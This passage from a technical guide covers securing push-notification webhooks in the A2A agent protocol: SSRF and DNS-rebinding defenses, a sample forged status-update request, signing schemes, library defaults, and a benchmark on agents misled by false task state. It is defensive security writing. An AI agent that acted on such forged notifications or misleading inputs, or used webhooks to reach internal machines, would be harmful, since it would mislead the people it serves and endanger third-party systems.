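3. Look up the host name once, asking for both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. If the URL contains a numeric address, use that address in the next step.
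4. Test every address returned, and stop if any of them is not public. HTTP software often tries a second address when the first fails, so an attacker could list a dead public address together with 10.0.0.12.
5. Connect to one of the tested addresses without looking up the name again, and check the certificate against the original host name.
6. Refuse redirects and treat them as failed deliveries. This also keeps the client's webhook secret from going to a host that the server hasn't tested. A customer who has moved its webhook has to register the new address.
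7. Set a time limit and a size limit. The time limit should cover the whole exchange, because a hostile receiver can keep a connection busy by sending one byte at a time. The server needs only the status code from the reply, so it can stop reading after a few kilobytes.

Programmers often get step 5 wrong. The simplest way to connect to a chosen address is to replace the host name in the URL with it, but UnveilScan's *SSRF defense in depth* warns that the certificate, which was issued for the name, then no longer matches. Some programmers respond by turning off certificate checks, which would let anyone who can intercept the connection read the supplier report. The right approach is to connect to the tested address but give the encryption software the original name, both to send to the receiver and to compare with the certificate. The HTTP `Host` header should also contain that name.

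Using the IP address found at registration for the whole task would avoid repeated lookups, but it would break legitimate webhooks. Many companies host theirs behind cloud services whose IP addresses change without notice. The IP address that the purchasing firm's domain name pointed to on Monday could belong to a different company by Wednesday.

A check at registration is still useful, because the client learns at once that its address is unacceptable. basemind, an A2A library, rejects private numeric addresses at registration and checks host names at delivery. If a server looks up names at registration, it should return the same error whether a name leads to a private address or does not exist. Otherwise, a customer could try names such as `backup.internal` and learn which machines the vetting company has.

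When an address fails the test at delivery, the server should drop the notification and record the reason, but let the task continue. An honest client can still get the result by calling `GetTask`.

### How DNS rebinding defeats a check at registration

Suppose the vetting company's server accepts plain HTTP and tests addresses only at registration. The other customer owns the domain `attacker.example` and runs the DNS server that answers lookups for it.

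| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The customer registers `http://hooks.attacker.example:8080/jobs/nightly-backup/cancel`. The server looks up the name, gets the customer's own public address and accepts it. The DNS answer is valid for 60 seconds. |
| Monday 09:05 | The customer changes the name's address to 10.0.0.12. |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The vetting agent pauses the customer's task to ask a question. The server looks up the name again so that it can send the notification, and gets 10.0.0.12. |
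| One second later | The server sends the POST, and the machine at 10.0.0.12 cancels the nightly backup. |

Monday's test result was correct, but the address had changed by Tuesday. Step 4 stops this attack because the server tests the new address, 10.0.0.12, before connecting on Tuesday and rejects it.

A server that repeats the test at delivery can still fail if it then passes the host name to an ordinary HTTP library, which does its own lookup. The attacker's DNS server can give a different answer each time:

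| Tuesday | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00.000 | The test looks up the name and gets the public address. The webhook passes. |
| 14:00:00.020 | The HTTP library looks up the name and gets 10.0.0.12. |
| 14:00:00.021 | The library connects to 10.0.0.12. |

Step 5 stops this version, because the server connects to the address it has just tested and makes no second lookup.

An attacker can exploit the 20-millisecond gap by trying repeatedly. Include Security demonstrated the attack using a public service that switches a name between two addresses, and sent requests in a loop until the two lookups gave different answers. Suppose that each lookup independently returns the public or the private address with equal probability. A delivery reaches the internal machine one time in four, when the test gets the public address and the library gets the private one. Over ten deliveries, the chance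 of at least one success is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. If the server caches DNS answers, both lookups may return the same one, but the attacker can keep trying throughout a two-day task.

HTTPS would also have protected the backup. The machine at 10.0.0.12 has no certificate for `hooks.attacker.example`, so the TLS handshake would fail before the server sent the POST. This is a good second barrier, but the server would still have opened a TCP connection to an internal machine. The attacker might be able to tell from the delay whether the port is open.

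### Making the receiver prove control

The procedure doesn't protect the hotel when an attacker registers its booking site as a webhook, because the site has a public address and a valid certificate. The server has to check whether the client controls the address.

The A2A Project's 2025 guide recommended testing a webhook before sending it the first real notification. The server creates a unique value, called a `validationToken`, and sends it to the webhook in the URL or a header of a GET or OPTIONS request. The webhook must respond appropriately, for example by sending the value back. The hotel's site has no code for this, so the registration fails. The test also catches a mistyped domain, unless its owner deliberately answers such tests.

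In the earlier example, 2,000 registrations produced 80,000 requests to the hotel. If every registration fails the test, the hotel receives only 2,000 requests, one per registration. The attacker no longer multiplies its traffic, and the server can reduce the requests further by refusing new registrations for a host after a few failures.

The test request goes to an address that the client chose and hasn't yet proved it controls. If the server doesn't check the address first, a client can use the test itself for an SSRF attack. A GET request can reach internal services that ignore a POST. The server has to apply all seven steps to the test request and return the same error to the client for every failure.

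The server should require a success code and a reply that contains only the token. Many websites repeat the requested address in their "page not found" message. If the token is in the URL and the server only checks that it appears somewhere in the reply, such a site passes the test without its owner's knowledge.

The test also proves control only at the moment it is run. The attacker could pass the test with its own machine and then change its DNS record to the hotel's address. The procedure accepts the new address because it is public. With HTTPS, the certificate check stops the notification because the hotel has no certificate for the attacker's domain, but with plain HTTP the notification goes through.

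Version 1.0 kept little of this advice. Section 13.2 doesn't mention proof of control. *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks*, the 2026 version of the guide, still lists "ownership verification" as a possible measure but omits the token and the procedure. Svix also notes in its guide to A2A notifications that the protocol has no such handshake.

Without a common format, each server operator that requires proof has to design its own. A webhook that follows every rule in the specification will fail the test because it isn't built to answer in that format. The vetting company could document its format, or it could let customers use its website to prove they control a domain before they send any tasks. With the second option, the purchasing firm would add a code to its DNS records once, and its webhook would need no new software.

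### Addresses agreed in advance

The two companies could also agree on the webhook's host name when they sign their contract. If the vetting company's server sends the purchasing firm's notifications only to `hooks.firm.example`, an intruder with the firm's login can't direct them to a different host. This restriction also protects the hotel and internal machines, and it catches mistyped host names.

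Each customer needs a separate list. If all customers shared one, the other customer could register the purchasing firm's webhook for its own tasks and flood it. Entries also need to name exact hosts, because a rule that accepts anything beginning with `https://hooks.firm.example` would also accept `https://hooks.firm.example.attacker.example`. Approving a cloud provider's whole domain is no safer, because anyone can rent a host name there.

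The delivery procedure is still necessary for agreed addresses, because an approved site may redirect elsewhere, and somebody who takes over the firm's DNS records can point the approved name at a private address such as 10.0.0.12.

The main drawback is the work of maintaining the list. Convoy, which makes software for sending webhooks, considers it bad practice to make every customer register addresses through customer support because this is slow and inefficient. A list makes sense for a vetting company with 20 long-term clients, but probably not for one that signs up hundreds of customers a week.

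### Outbound firewalls and proxies

A mistake in the address test matters less if the network blocks the connection. OWASP recommends putting the software that fetches from or sends to outside addresses in a separate network, with a firewall that blocks all internal traffic except what the software needs. In the vetting company's case, one machine would collect finished notifications from a queue and send them. It could reach that queue and the public internet, but not the backup machine. The firewall would block connections to 10.0.0.12 no matter how the attacker had written the address.

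Include Security considers firewalls too blunt for many existing systems. In a large application, one part may have a good reason to contact an internal service while the part that sends webhooks doesn't, and a firewall can't easily distinguish them if they run on the same machine. Firewalls also do little to protect other programs on the sending machine. Include Security therefore recommends that internal services also require a login, which helps unless the attacker can guess the credentials.

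It prefers an outbound proxy, a server that all outgoing requests must pass through. Its example is Smokescreen, Stripe's open-source proxy, which by default refuses connections to internal addresses and can apply different rules to each program that uses it. A firewall then blocks any request that tries to avoid the proxy. This covers requests that a programmer forgot to protect, including those made by third-party libraries. All notifications also leave from a few known addresses, so the purchasing firm can set its firewall to accept webhook traffic only from those.

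The vetting company would have to run the proxy and keep its rules up to date. It would also have to either test addresses in the proxy or have its server give the proxy the tested address. If the server tests an address but gives the proxy only the host name, the proxy does a new lookup, and the server's test no longer protects against rebinding.

| Measure | Protects internal machines? | Protects third parties? | Main cost | Where it fits |
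|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step procedure | Yes, if they have private addresses | No | Careful code wherever the server sends webhooks | Every server |
| Proof of control | Partly | Yes, with HTTPS | Clients must support each server's format | Services open to new customers |
| Agreed addresses | Yes, together with the procedure | Yes | Administration for each customer | A small number of known clients |
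| Outbound firewall | Yes, except programs on the sending machine | No | Separating the sender from other systems | Operators that control their own network |
| Outbound proxy | Yes | Only with a list of approved domains | Running and updating the proxy | Companies with many programs that send requests |

Operators can combine these, although Include Security warns that keeping the same list of addresses in several places creates extra work and that the copies must match. For a public service like the vetting agent, the best combination is probably the seven-step procedure, a firewall around the sender, and proof of control. The procedure and the firewall overlap, but they fail for different reasons. In its own cloud, Svix had network controls around the machines that send webhooks, in addition to its filter. A company running the same software on its own network may have had only the filter.

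### When private addresses are legitimate

Some A2A deployments run entirely on a private network. A manufacturer's planning agent might delegate work to a scheduling agent in the same building, or both agents might run in containers on one machine. Their webhooks have private addresses, so a server that rejects all private addresses can't deliver any notifications. Section 13.2's rule is only a SHOULD, so an operator with a good reason can make an exception.

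The official Python library's developers planned for local webhook addresses. In *Prepare URL validation infrastructure for agent card and webhook SSRF protection*, ishymko calls them "perfectly fine for some deployments" and proposes a rule that blocks private networks except for listed hosts and ranges. protoLabs AI's A2A server similarly lets operators name trusted hosts on a Docker network that its address check would otherwise reject.

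Only the operator, not the client, should be able to add an exception, and each one should be as narrow as possible. Allowing the scheduling system's webhook at 10.0.4.20 on port 8443 opens one port on one machine, while allowing 10.0.0.0/8 opens 16.8 million addresses. The other steps still apply, including the ban on redirects. HTTPS takes more work on a private network because public certificate authorities don't issue certificates for internal names. The company has to issue its own certificates and set up the server to trust them.

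If a server handles both internal and outside clients and its exception for 10.0.4.20 applies to everyone, an outside customer can direct notifications to the scheduling system. The server could tie each exception to particular client accounts, but two separate senders are safer. The internal sender can reach the listed private addresses and accepts tasks only from the company's own agents. The external sender handles everyone else and has no route to the private network.

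## Telling a genuine notification from a forged one

Address checks protect the vetting company's network and third parties. The purchasing firm has a different problem: anyone who learns its webhook's address can send it a POST. Suppose the valve check fails on Wednesday because a sanctions database is down. The other customer, who found the webhook's address and the task's two IDs in a shared log, sends this:

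```
POST /a2a/valve-check HTTP/1.1
Host: hooks.firm.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json

{"statusUpdate": {
   "taskId": "0c8e5b1a-9d0f-4c57-8a44-2f6be1d7a390",
   "contextId": "51f7c2de-3b86-4e19-a7d5-90c4e8b2116f",
   "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"}}}
```

The request contains no secret. If the firm's webhook verifies only the format and the task ID, its agent treats the failed check as complete, and the firm signs with the supplier.

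An attacker can also forge the report itself by sending an `artifactUpdate`, the kind of notification that delivers an output. Its `append` field makes the client add the new text to an output it already has, so a forged update could add a reassuring last paragraph to a genuine report.

Forged questions work less directly. If the attacker sends *input-required* with a question about the firm's price limit, the firm's agent replies with `SendMessage`, which sends the answer to the real vetting agent. The attacker learns nothing unless the question contains a link and the firm's agent follows it. A forged *auth-required* update is more dangerous because credentials usually travel through a separate channel, so a link to a login page looks normal.

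### What the specification requires of the receiver

The A2A Protocol specification gives two different lists of the webhook's duties, one in section 4.3.3, on the format of notifications, and the other in section 13.2, on their security.

| Duty of the client's webhook | Section 4.3.3 | Section 13.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verify who sent the notification | SHOULD | MUST, using the credentials provided |
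| Check that the task ID matches an expected task | MUST | SHOULD |
| Acknowledge receipt with a success code | MUST | MUST |
| Act only once on duplicates | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Limit the rate of incoming notifications | Not mentioned | SHOULD |
| Use an HTTPS address | Not mentioned | SHOULD |

A webhook that follows the stricter wording in each row satisfies both sections. But the `authentication` field is optional, and if a client registered no credentials, its webhook has none to check. That webhook could arguably meet every MUST requirement and still accept the forged POST above.

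The two checks catch different problems. An attacker may know the task ID, so matching it doesn't prove who sent the notification. But the other customer could register the firm's webhook for its own task. The vetting agent's server would then send the firm a genuine notification about vetting that the firm never ordered, and the task ID check would reject it.

The webhook should verify the sender first. If it looked up the task ID first and gave a different error for unknown tasks, an outsider could use it to test which IDs are real. The webhook can answer a forged notification with a 401 (unauthorized), since it must return a success code only when it has successfully received a notification.

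### Tokens, bearer secrets and API keys

The simplest method is a fixed secret in the configuration's `token` field or, with the Bearer scheme, its `credentials` field. A correct secret proves that the sender has seen it. If the firm uses a different secret for every task, the secret also identifies which registration the notification belongs to.

The secret has to be long and random. Ghumare recommends a separate token for each configuration and a constant-time comparison, which takes equally long whatever the guess. An ordinary comparison stops at the first wrong character, so a guess that starts correctly takes slightly longer to reject, and an attacker could in principle use the timing to find the secret one character at a time.

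A2A Protocol's 2025 guide describes two variants that usually cover all of the firm's tasks. With an API key, the two companies agree on a secret in advance, and the server sends it in a header such as `X-Api-Key`. If the key leaks, an attacker can forge notifications about any of the firm's checks until the firm replaces it. With OAuth 2.0, a standard for issuing access tokens, the server obtains a token that is meant for this webhook and expires after a set time, so a thief can use a stolen token only until then.

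None of these secrets shows whether somebody changed the body of a notification, because the server sends the same string whatever the body contains. HTTPS prevents changes in transit, but the encrypted connection often ends at a gateway or an outside notification service, which passes the request on. Somebody with access to that machine can change "failed" to "completed" and leave the header alone. Even read access to its logs is enough to copy the secret and send a forged notification with it.

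### HMAC signatures

An HMAC is a keyed checksum of a message. The firm and the vetting agent share a key *K*, and for each message *m* the server computes:

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = *H*((*K* ⊕ *opad*) ∥ *H*((*K* ⊕ *ipad*) ∥ *m*))

*H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The symbol ∥ joins two strings, ⊕ combines them bit by bit, and *opad* and *ipad* are fixed constants. The software first pads *K* to the block length of the hash. The formula applies *H* twice because, with a single SHA-256 hash of the key followed by the message, anyone who saw one valid checksum could compute another for the same message with extra text at the end, without knowing the key.

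The server sends the checksum but not the key. The firm's webhook recomputes the checksum from what it received and compares the result with the one the server sent. An attacker who changes the body can't produce a matching checksum without the key.

Suppose the server signs the time and the body together and adds an event ID, which is unique to each update. A2A defines no headers for this, so the header names here are made up:

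```
X-Timestamp: 1796220000
X-Signature: HMAC-SHA256(key, "1796220000." + body)

body = {"statusUpdate":{"taskId":"0c8e5b1a-...","contextId":"51f7c2de-...",
        "status":{"state":"TASK_STATE_FAILED"},
        "metadata":{"eventId":"evt-31"}}}
```

The notification's timestamp is 14:00:00 UTC on December 2, 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970. The notification reports a failed check, and the firm's agent responds by ordering a new one, so acting on it twice would cost the firm an extra fee. An attacker has copied the whole request from a gateway's log. The webhook rejects any request more than 300 seconds old, checks the signature, and then looks for the event ID in a record of those it has already used.

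| Arrival | What arrives | Age | Signature | Event ID | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:01 | The genuine notification | 1 s | Matches | New | The firm orders a new check |
| 14:01:40 | The copy, with FAILED changed to COMPLETED | 100 s | Doesn't match | Not checked | Rejected |
| 14:03:20 | An exact copy | 200 s | Matches | Already used | Acknowledged, but no new order |
| 14:06:40 | An exact copy | 400 s | Not checked | Not checked | Rejected as too old |
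| 14:06:50 | The copy, with a current timestamp | 0 s | Doesn't match | Not checked | Rejected |

The copy at 14:03:20 is a replay that passes both the time check and the signature check, so only the record of used IDs stops it. The last row shows why the signature has to cover the timestamp. The signature also has to cover the event ID, which it does here because the ID is in the signed body.

The webhook must compute the HMAC over the exact bytes it received. If it first parses the JSON and writes it out again, the spacing may change and a genuine notification will fail verification. It also has to check and record the event ID in one database step. Otherwise, two copies that arrive at the same moment on two machines could both look new.

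The record has to last at least as long as a copied notification could pass the time check. That is ten minutes if the webhook also accepts timestamps up to five minutes ahead to allow for a fast clock.

Some systems leave out the timestamp. Agent Community documents an HMAC scheme for its own webhooks, not for A2A, that signs only the body. The receiver must prevent replays by checking for an existing record of the same event before it acts. This works as long as the receiver keeps its records, but it can never safely delete them because the signatures don't expire.

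### Signed tokens and published keys

With an HMAC, both companies hold the same key, so a leak at either one lets an attacker forge notifications. With public-key signatures, the vetting agent signs with a private key that it never shares, and the firm verifies with a public key that anyone may see. A leak at the firm therefore doesn't expose the signing key.

The 2025 guide gives an example that uses a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of statements called claims. The server sends the token in the `Authorization` header, and the webhook fetches the public key from an address where the vetting company publishes its keys. The guide lists these claims:

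| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | Who issued the token |
| `aud` | The webhook it is meant for |
| `iat`, `exp` | When the server issued it and when it expires |
| `jti` | A unique ID, for catching replays |
| `taskId` | The task |

The listed claims don't include a hash of the notification body, so the token's signature doesn't protect the body. With these claims alone, an attacker can attach a genuine token to a different body.

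The other customer could exploit an incomplete check without intercepting anything. It starts its own task and receives a notification signed with the vetting agent's real key. It then copies the token from that notification into a POST to the firm's webhook, with a body reporting that the valve check is complete. If the webhook verifies only the signature and the expiry time, it accepts the forged notification.

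Checking `aud` stops this, because the token names the other customer's webhook, and so does comparing the `taskId` claim with the task ID in the body. But someone at a gateway that handles the firm's own notifications can intercept a genuine one, change "failed" to "completed" and send it on. Every claim in that token is correct, and its `jti` is unused because the original never arrived.

Including a hash of the body in the token closes this gap. *push notifications*, the documentation of a Ruby library for A2A, describes a token with a `payload_hash` claim, the SHA-256 hash of the request body. The webhook hashes the body it received and compares the result with the claim. The token expires after five minutes, but the sample has no `aud` or `jti` claim. The other customer could therefore forward one of its own notifications unaltered to the firm, and the firm's webhook would have to reject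 it by its task ID.

The firm also has to know which keys to trust. It should get the address of the key list directly from the vetting company, because a forged token could point to the attacker's own list. It should also accept only the signing algorithm that the two companies agreed on, because some JWT software has accepted tokens whose header named no algorithm.

### Mutual TLS

In ordinary HTTPS, the firm's webhook presents a certificate to the vetting agent's server, but this doesn't verify who is calling the webhook. Mutual TLS requires the server to present a certificate too, and the webhook refuses the connection if it doesn't recognize that certificate. The encrypted connection then protects the notification's body and prevents anyone on the network from replaying it.

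This protection covers only the connection itself. If a gateway decrypts the traffic, the firm's agent has to trust that the gateway checked the certificate and passed on the body unchanged. The certificate also identifies only the vetting company, not the task. If the other customer registers the firm's webhook for its own task, the notification still comes from the vetting company's machine with the vetting company's certificate. A separate secret for each task lets the firm's agent detect this, because the other customer doesn't know the firm's secret.

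| Method | What a valid notification proves | Can somebody who has seen one request forge another? | Does the configuration contain a secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-task token or fixed bearer secret | The sender has seen this registration's secret | Yes | Yes |
| API key | The sender has seen a secret shared by many tasks | Yes, for any task | Usually |
| OAuth access token | The sender has a current token for this webhook | Yes, until it expires | No |
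| HMAC | Somebody with the key signed this body | No | Only if the client sends the key there |
| JWT without a body hash | The vetting agent signed the claims | Yes, until it expires or the webhook has seen its ID | No |
| JWT with a body hash | The vetting agent signed this body | No | No |
| Mutual TLS | The calling machine holds the vetting company's private key | No | No |

### What version 1.0 changed

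A2A Protocol's specification for version 1.0 is much less detailed on these methods than the 2025 guide.

| | 2025 guide | Version 1.0 specification |
|---|---|---|
| Header for the `token` field | `X-A2A-Notification-Token`, as an example | None named |
| Authentication | A list of schemes; describes OAuth, API keys, HMAC, JWT and mutual TLS | One scheme and one credential; gives Bearer, Basic and Digest as examples |
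| Body | No fixed format | One of four objects |
| Replay | Timestamps and single-use IDs | Only the advice to act once on duplicates |
| Finding the sender's public keys | A published key list | No rule for notifications |
| Separate secret for each configuration | Suggested for the token | SHOULD |
| Rate limits at the webhook | Not mentioned | SHOULD |

The fixed body format is an improvement because a webhook can reject anything that doesn't fit it. But Svix's *How A2A push notifications work* points out that version 1.0 defines no signature scheme, so every server needs its own and every receiver has to support each one.

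Which header carries the token is also unsettled. The specification's general format for a notification includes an `Authorization` header but none for the token, and its worked example registers only a Bearer secret. The 2026 guide, *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks*, still describes the token as something for the client to validate. In practice, the header depends on the software. The official Python library uses `X-A2A-Notification-Token`. A Rust library documented on Docs.rs uses `a2a-notification-token`, without the `X-`, and puts the word "Bearer" before the credentials whatever scheme the client registered.

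The `credentials` field is in principle the safest choice, because the server MUST send what it contains. However, *feat: add auth header to push notifications* (wondr-wclabs, 2026) reported that the official Python library ignored the `authentication` field and sent no `Authorization` header. The project had not merged the proposed fix by June 2026. A client that relied on that field would reject every genuine notification, or its developer might turn the check off to make notifications work. A client can work around this by registering the same random secret in both fields, accepting it in any of these headers, and rejecting requests that have it in none of them.

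Signatures fit the `scheme` and `credentials` fields poorly. The scheme must come from the official registry of HTTP authentication methods, and the server copies the stored credentials into the header. An HMAC changes with every notification, so a stored string can't hold it. Putting the HMAC key in `credentials` would be a serious mistake, because a server that isn't set up to use it for signing would send the key in the header.

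A JWT fits better because it is a kind of bearer token. The server still has to generate a new one each time instead of copying the stored value, and there is no standard field for requesting this. The Ruby library leaves the stored value empty and creates the token from its private key. Mutual TLS needs no field because it works at the connection level. To use any of these methods, the two companies have to agree outside the protocol or define an extension.

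### Fetching the task to confirm

The firm can avoid most of this difficulty by treating a notification only as a hint that something has changed. Its webhook checks the secret, acknowledges the notification and discards everything in the body except the task ID. The firm's agent then calls `GetTask` and acts only on the reply.

This works because the firm's agent opens the second connection itself, using the address it saved from the Agent Card on Monday. It then checks the server's certificate and logs in. It must not take the server's address, or a link to the report, from the notification. When the forged "completed" message arrives, the agent calls `GetTask` and receives the real state, *failed*. The agent never reads a forged report, and a forged request for credentials fails because the real task isn't waiting for any. The specification mentions this use of `GetTask` but doesn't require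 it.

For the valve check, HTTPS, a random secret for this one task and a `GetTask` call would probably be enough. The firm loses little if somebody at a gateway alters the notification body, and a replay only makes it fetch the same task again. A signature becomes more useful when the firm's agent acts directly on the notification's contents, for example because the remote agent sends hundreds of updates an hour and fetching the task each time would be too slow.

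Calling `GetTask` can't confirm every notification. Version 1.0 lets a server push a bare message, and if that message is missing from the `GetTask` reply, it may be forged, or the server may not have stored it. The specification forbids relying on messages to deliver critical information, so the firm's agent can safely ignore an instruction that it finds only in a notification.

An attacker can also block notifications, and a server may stop trying to deliver them after repeated failures. The firm's agent should therefore call `GetTask` every few hours even if no notification arrives.

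### When the remote agent supplies false information

`GetTask` confirms what the vetting agent's server currently holds. If the vetting agent is dishonest, compromised or mistaken, or if an intruder has already steered the task to the wrong company, the reply repeats the false result. Signatures and certificates don't help either, since the false report comes from the vetting agent itself.

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often false information from a legitimate participant changes the result of a longer job. It used 975 pairs of simulated business tasks for A2A and two other agent protocols, in finance, healthcare, logistics, research and travel. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail that a participant with ordinary permissions controls. Agents running MiniMax-M3, GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.6 Terra worked through both versions and could check evidence, use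 tools and refuse requests. The attacker couldn't steal or forge credentials, so the benchmark tests what can happen after every check on the sender has passed and doesn't cover forged webhooks.

The category closest to false task state is "object validity", where an agent reuses something that is out of date, replayed or attached to the wrong task. On A2A, this initial error occurred in 97.6% to 99.9% of completed pairs, depending on the model. In 87.1% to 90.0% of those cases, later agents failed to contain the error and it changed the outcome.

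In another category, on a protocol called ANP, agents usually received the attacker's false information, but it changed the outcome in only 7.1% to 19.4% of cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that later agents reinterpreted the information or demanded evidence before relying on it.

One defense is a guard that checks whether each object belongs to the current task and has authority for its proposed use. On the A2A finance tasks in the object-validity category, run with MiniMax-M3, the guard reduced first-step attack success from 83.9% to 50.6%. The share of those successes that changed the outcome fell from 64.1% to 17.4%. Completion fell from 100% to 97.2%.

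These percentages are more precise than the design seems to allow. This category has 50 A2A pairs per model and only 10 in finance, and the paper's totals imply one run of each pair. The completion rate in finance could then only be a multiple of 10%, so 97.2% is hard to explain. The model that ran the agents also judged many of the outcomes, so it could have missed its own errors. The large gap between the guarded and unguarded runs is more informative than the exact figures.

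The purchasing firm can guard against a false report by checking it against a source that the vetting agent doesn't control. Before the firm signs, its own agent could look up the registration number in the public company register, or order a second check elsewhere if the contract is large enough.

The firm should also log what its agent did with each result. Liu and colleagues asked a model to identify the agent responsible for each harmful A2A outcome, using a measure that penalizes both missing responsible agents and wrongly blaming others. The model scored 20.0% on average with A2A's own records, and 100% with records that linked each object to the agent that used it and to what followed.

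### Duplicates and late arrivals

Legitimate servers sometimes send duplicates, and version 1.0 has no event ID for recognizing them. Svix suggests identifying them by the task ID and the change of state together, so that a second report of the same task reaching the same state has no effect.

This rule can discard genuine updates. On Tuesday the vetting agent might pause twice, first to ask which company is meant and later to ask about a missing document. Both times, the task goes from *working* to *input-required*. If the webhook treats the second change as a duplicate, it never passes on the second question, and the check stays paused. Comparing the status timestamp or the ID of the attached message as well would distinguish the two changes, although both fields are optional.

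A report sent in pieces is harder to handle because if an `artifactUpdate` with `append` set arrives twice, the client adds the same paragraph twice. The update has no sequence number that the client could use to detect the duplicate. Fetching the whole task avoids this problem.

Retries can also deliver updates out of order. Tuesday's question might arrive on Wednesday, after the notice of completion. A common rule is to ignore any update to a task that has already reached a terminal state. But if a client applies this rule to unconfirmed notifications, it will discard a genuine "failed" that arrives after a forged "completed". The firm's agent should mark a task as finished only after `GetTask` has confirmed it.

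Late retries can also fall outside the five-minute window. If the webhook is down for ten minutes and the server resends the original request, the webhook rejects a genuine notification because its timestamp is too old. The server has to sign each attempt with a new timestamp but keep the same event ID.

### Floods of false notifications

An attacker who can't forge a valid notification can still send thousands of invalid ones. The webhook should reject these with as little work as possible, by limiting the size of the body and checking a fixed secret before reading the body. Each signed token includes the name of the key that signed it. If the webhook looks up every unknown name, an attacker can make it send a request to the vetting company for each false notification. To prevent this, the webhook should keep a copy of the key list and refresh it at most once every few minutes.

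If the firm's agent treats notifications as hints to fetch the task, every false notification triggers a `GetTask` call when the attacker has the secret or the webhook doesn't require one. The vetting agent's server may then block the firm for sending too many requests. The firm's agent can prevent this by combining notifications about the same task and fetching it at most once every few seconds.

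A rate limit can also block the real notification. If the webhook counts every request toward one limit, an attacker can use up that limit, and the vetting agent's server then receives errors until it stops retrying. Counting unauthenticated requests separately avoids this.

### Changing and protecting the secret

The specification says clients SHOULD change their notification secrets periodically. This matters little for the valve check, whose secret is useless once the task is over, but more for a task that lasts months or a key that covers many tasks.

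A2A has no operation for changing a stored configuration. To replace a secret, the firm has to register a second configuration with the new secret and then delete the first. If it deleted the old configuration before registering the new one, it could miss an update in between. While both configurations exist, the server sends every notification twice, once with each secret, so the webhook has to accept both secrets but act on each notification only once. It should keep accepting the old secret for a few minutes after the deletion, in case a notification is already on its way.

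Published keys are easier to change. The vetting company adds the new public key to its list, waits until its customers' webhooks have had time to fetch it, and starts signing with the matching private key. It can remove the old public key after the last token signed with the old private key has expired.

A secret can also leak through the configuration, because servers are not required to mask it in replies. An intruder who gets past the ownership check can then forge notifications, and so can a colleague who was only supposed to see the webhook's address. An HMAC key stored there can leak in the same way. Signed JWTs and mutual TLS avoid this problem because the configuration then contains nothing that would help a forger.

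The vetting agent's server has to send the actual bearer secret, so it can't store only a hash of it, as websites do with passwords. It can encrypt the stored copy and leave the secret out of every reply, since the firm already knows the secret and doesn't need it sent back.

Chains of agents expose credentials to more parties. Lotfi and colleagues warn that a compromised intermediary can keep credentials forwarded through it and use them beyond its assigned task. If the firm orders its checks through a procurement agent, that agent should register its own webhook with the vetting agent and notify the firm separately, using a different secret. A leak at the vetting agent then doesn't let anyone forge notifications to the firm, although the procurement agent could still pass on false ones.

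## What A2A software checks by default

Most developers build an A2A server on a library that already handles messages and task states. If the library leaves out a security check, the finished agent will often lack it too. The Agentic AI Foundation lists six official libraries, for Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C# and Rust. Suppose the vetting company uses one of them, adds a login and writes no other security code. The library's defaults then determine whether the other customer can read the valve check or aim a webhook at the backup machine.

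### The Python library

Issue 786 in the Python library's public tracker is a request for SSRF protection on webhooks and authorization checks on task operations. The project numbers its issues and pull requests in one sequence, which places this one between February 19 and March 25, 2026. The earlier date is when ishymko (2026) proposed letting clients list and delete their webhooks.

On March 25, amit-raut submitted pull request 895, which proposed two checks. The client library would look up every address in an Agent Card when it fetched the card, and reject private ones. If a server's developer supplied a function called `get_caller_id`, the server would record the first caller to use each context ID and refuse everyone else, which would stop context injection. Without that function, the server would log a warning and accept the request. Neither check covered webhook addresses.

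Google's automated reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found a weakness in the second part. The server kept its record of context owners only in memory, so after a restart the first caller to present the firm's context ID would become the context's owner.

A contributor, mikeas1, objected to the whole approach on March 30. The protocol allows agents at internal addresses, so the library can't ban them. The library never finds and contacts agents by itself, so the developer is responsible for deciding which cards to trust. And the protocol doesn't reserve a context for one user. mikeas1 was willing to add support for pluggable authorization policies, but not to enforce one policy for everyone. amit-raut accepted this and offered to drop the warning and turn the address check into a tool that developers could call.

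The point about trust is reasonable for Agent Cards, because a developer can choose which agents to contact. It is weaker for webhooks, because the vetting company's developer doesn't choose those addresses and any customer can register one.

ishymko's issue 1023, *Prepare URL validation infrastructure for agent card and webhook SSRF protection*, followed in late April or early May, judging by its number. It proposed a single `UrlValidator` for cards and webhooks. The validator would parse the URL, look up the host's addresses and run a list of rules, any of which could reject the URL. One built-in rule would restrict the scheme, for example to HTTPS. Another would block private networks, except for hosts and ranges the operator had listed. The validator would return the addresses it had checked, so the sender could connect to one of them without a second lookup.

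This would stop DNS rebinding if the sender uses the returned addresses. However, the list of rules in ishymko's sketch is empty by default, so a developer who creates a validator without choosing rules gets no protection. The sketch also leaves out redirects. The issue had no recorded objections, but it also had no assignee and no code.

A2A Project's *Releases* (2026) lists the library's changes up to version 1.1.0, released on May 29, and includes neither the validator nor amit-raut's hook. By July the newest version on A2A Project's *A2A Python SDK* page was 1.1.2, but it is unclear whether that version added either of them.

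The project has made more progress on identifying callers. *refactor(server)!: add build_user function to DefaultContextBuilder to allow A2A user creation customization* (guglielmo-san, 2026), merged on April 3, lets developers define how the server turns a login into a user. Version 1.0.2 then fixed the server so that it would "deliver push notifications across all owners", so the library appears to store webhook registrations by owner. It is unclear whether its default task stores also restrict access to a task to its owner.

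The missing `Authorization` header has taken longer to fix. Tareqox (2025) proposed a change on December 16 in *feat: add Bearer authentication support for push notifications*, and wondr-wclabs proposed another in January and updated it in June for the 1.0 data format. Neither is listed in the release notes up to 1.1.0.

### The other official libraries

In the Java library, any authenticated user can read, change or cancel any task unless the developer adds an authorization component. On June 16, *feat!: add TaskAuthorizationProvider SPI for per-user task authorization* (kabir, 2026) proposed a standard way to add one. According to the A2A Project documentation in the same pull request, every deployment with several users must configure it. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* announced the library's first general release, but it is unclear whether that release includes the component.

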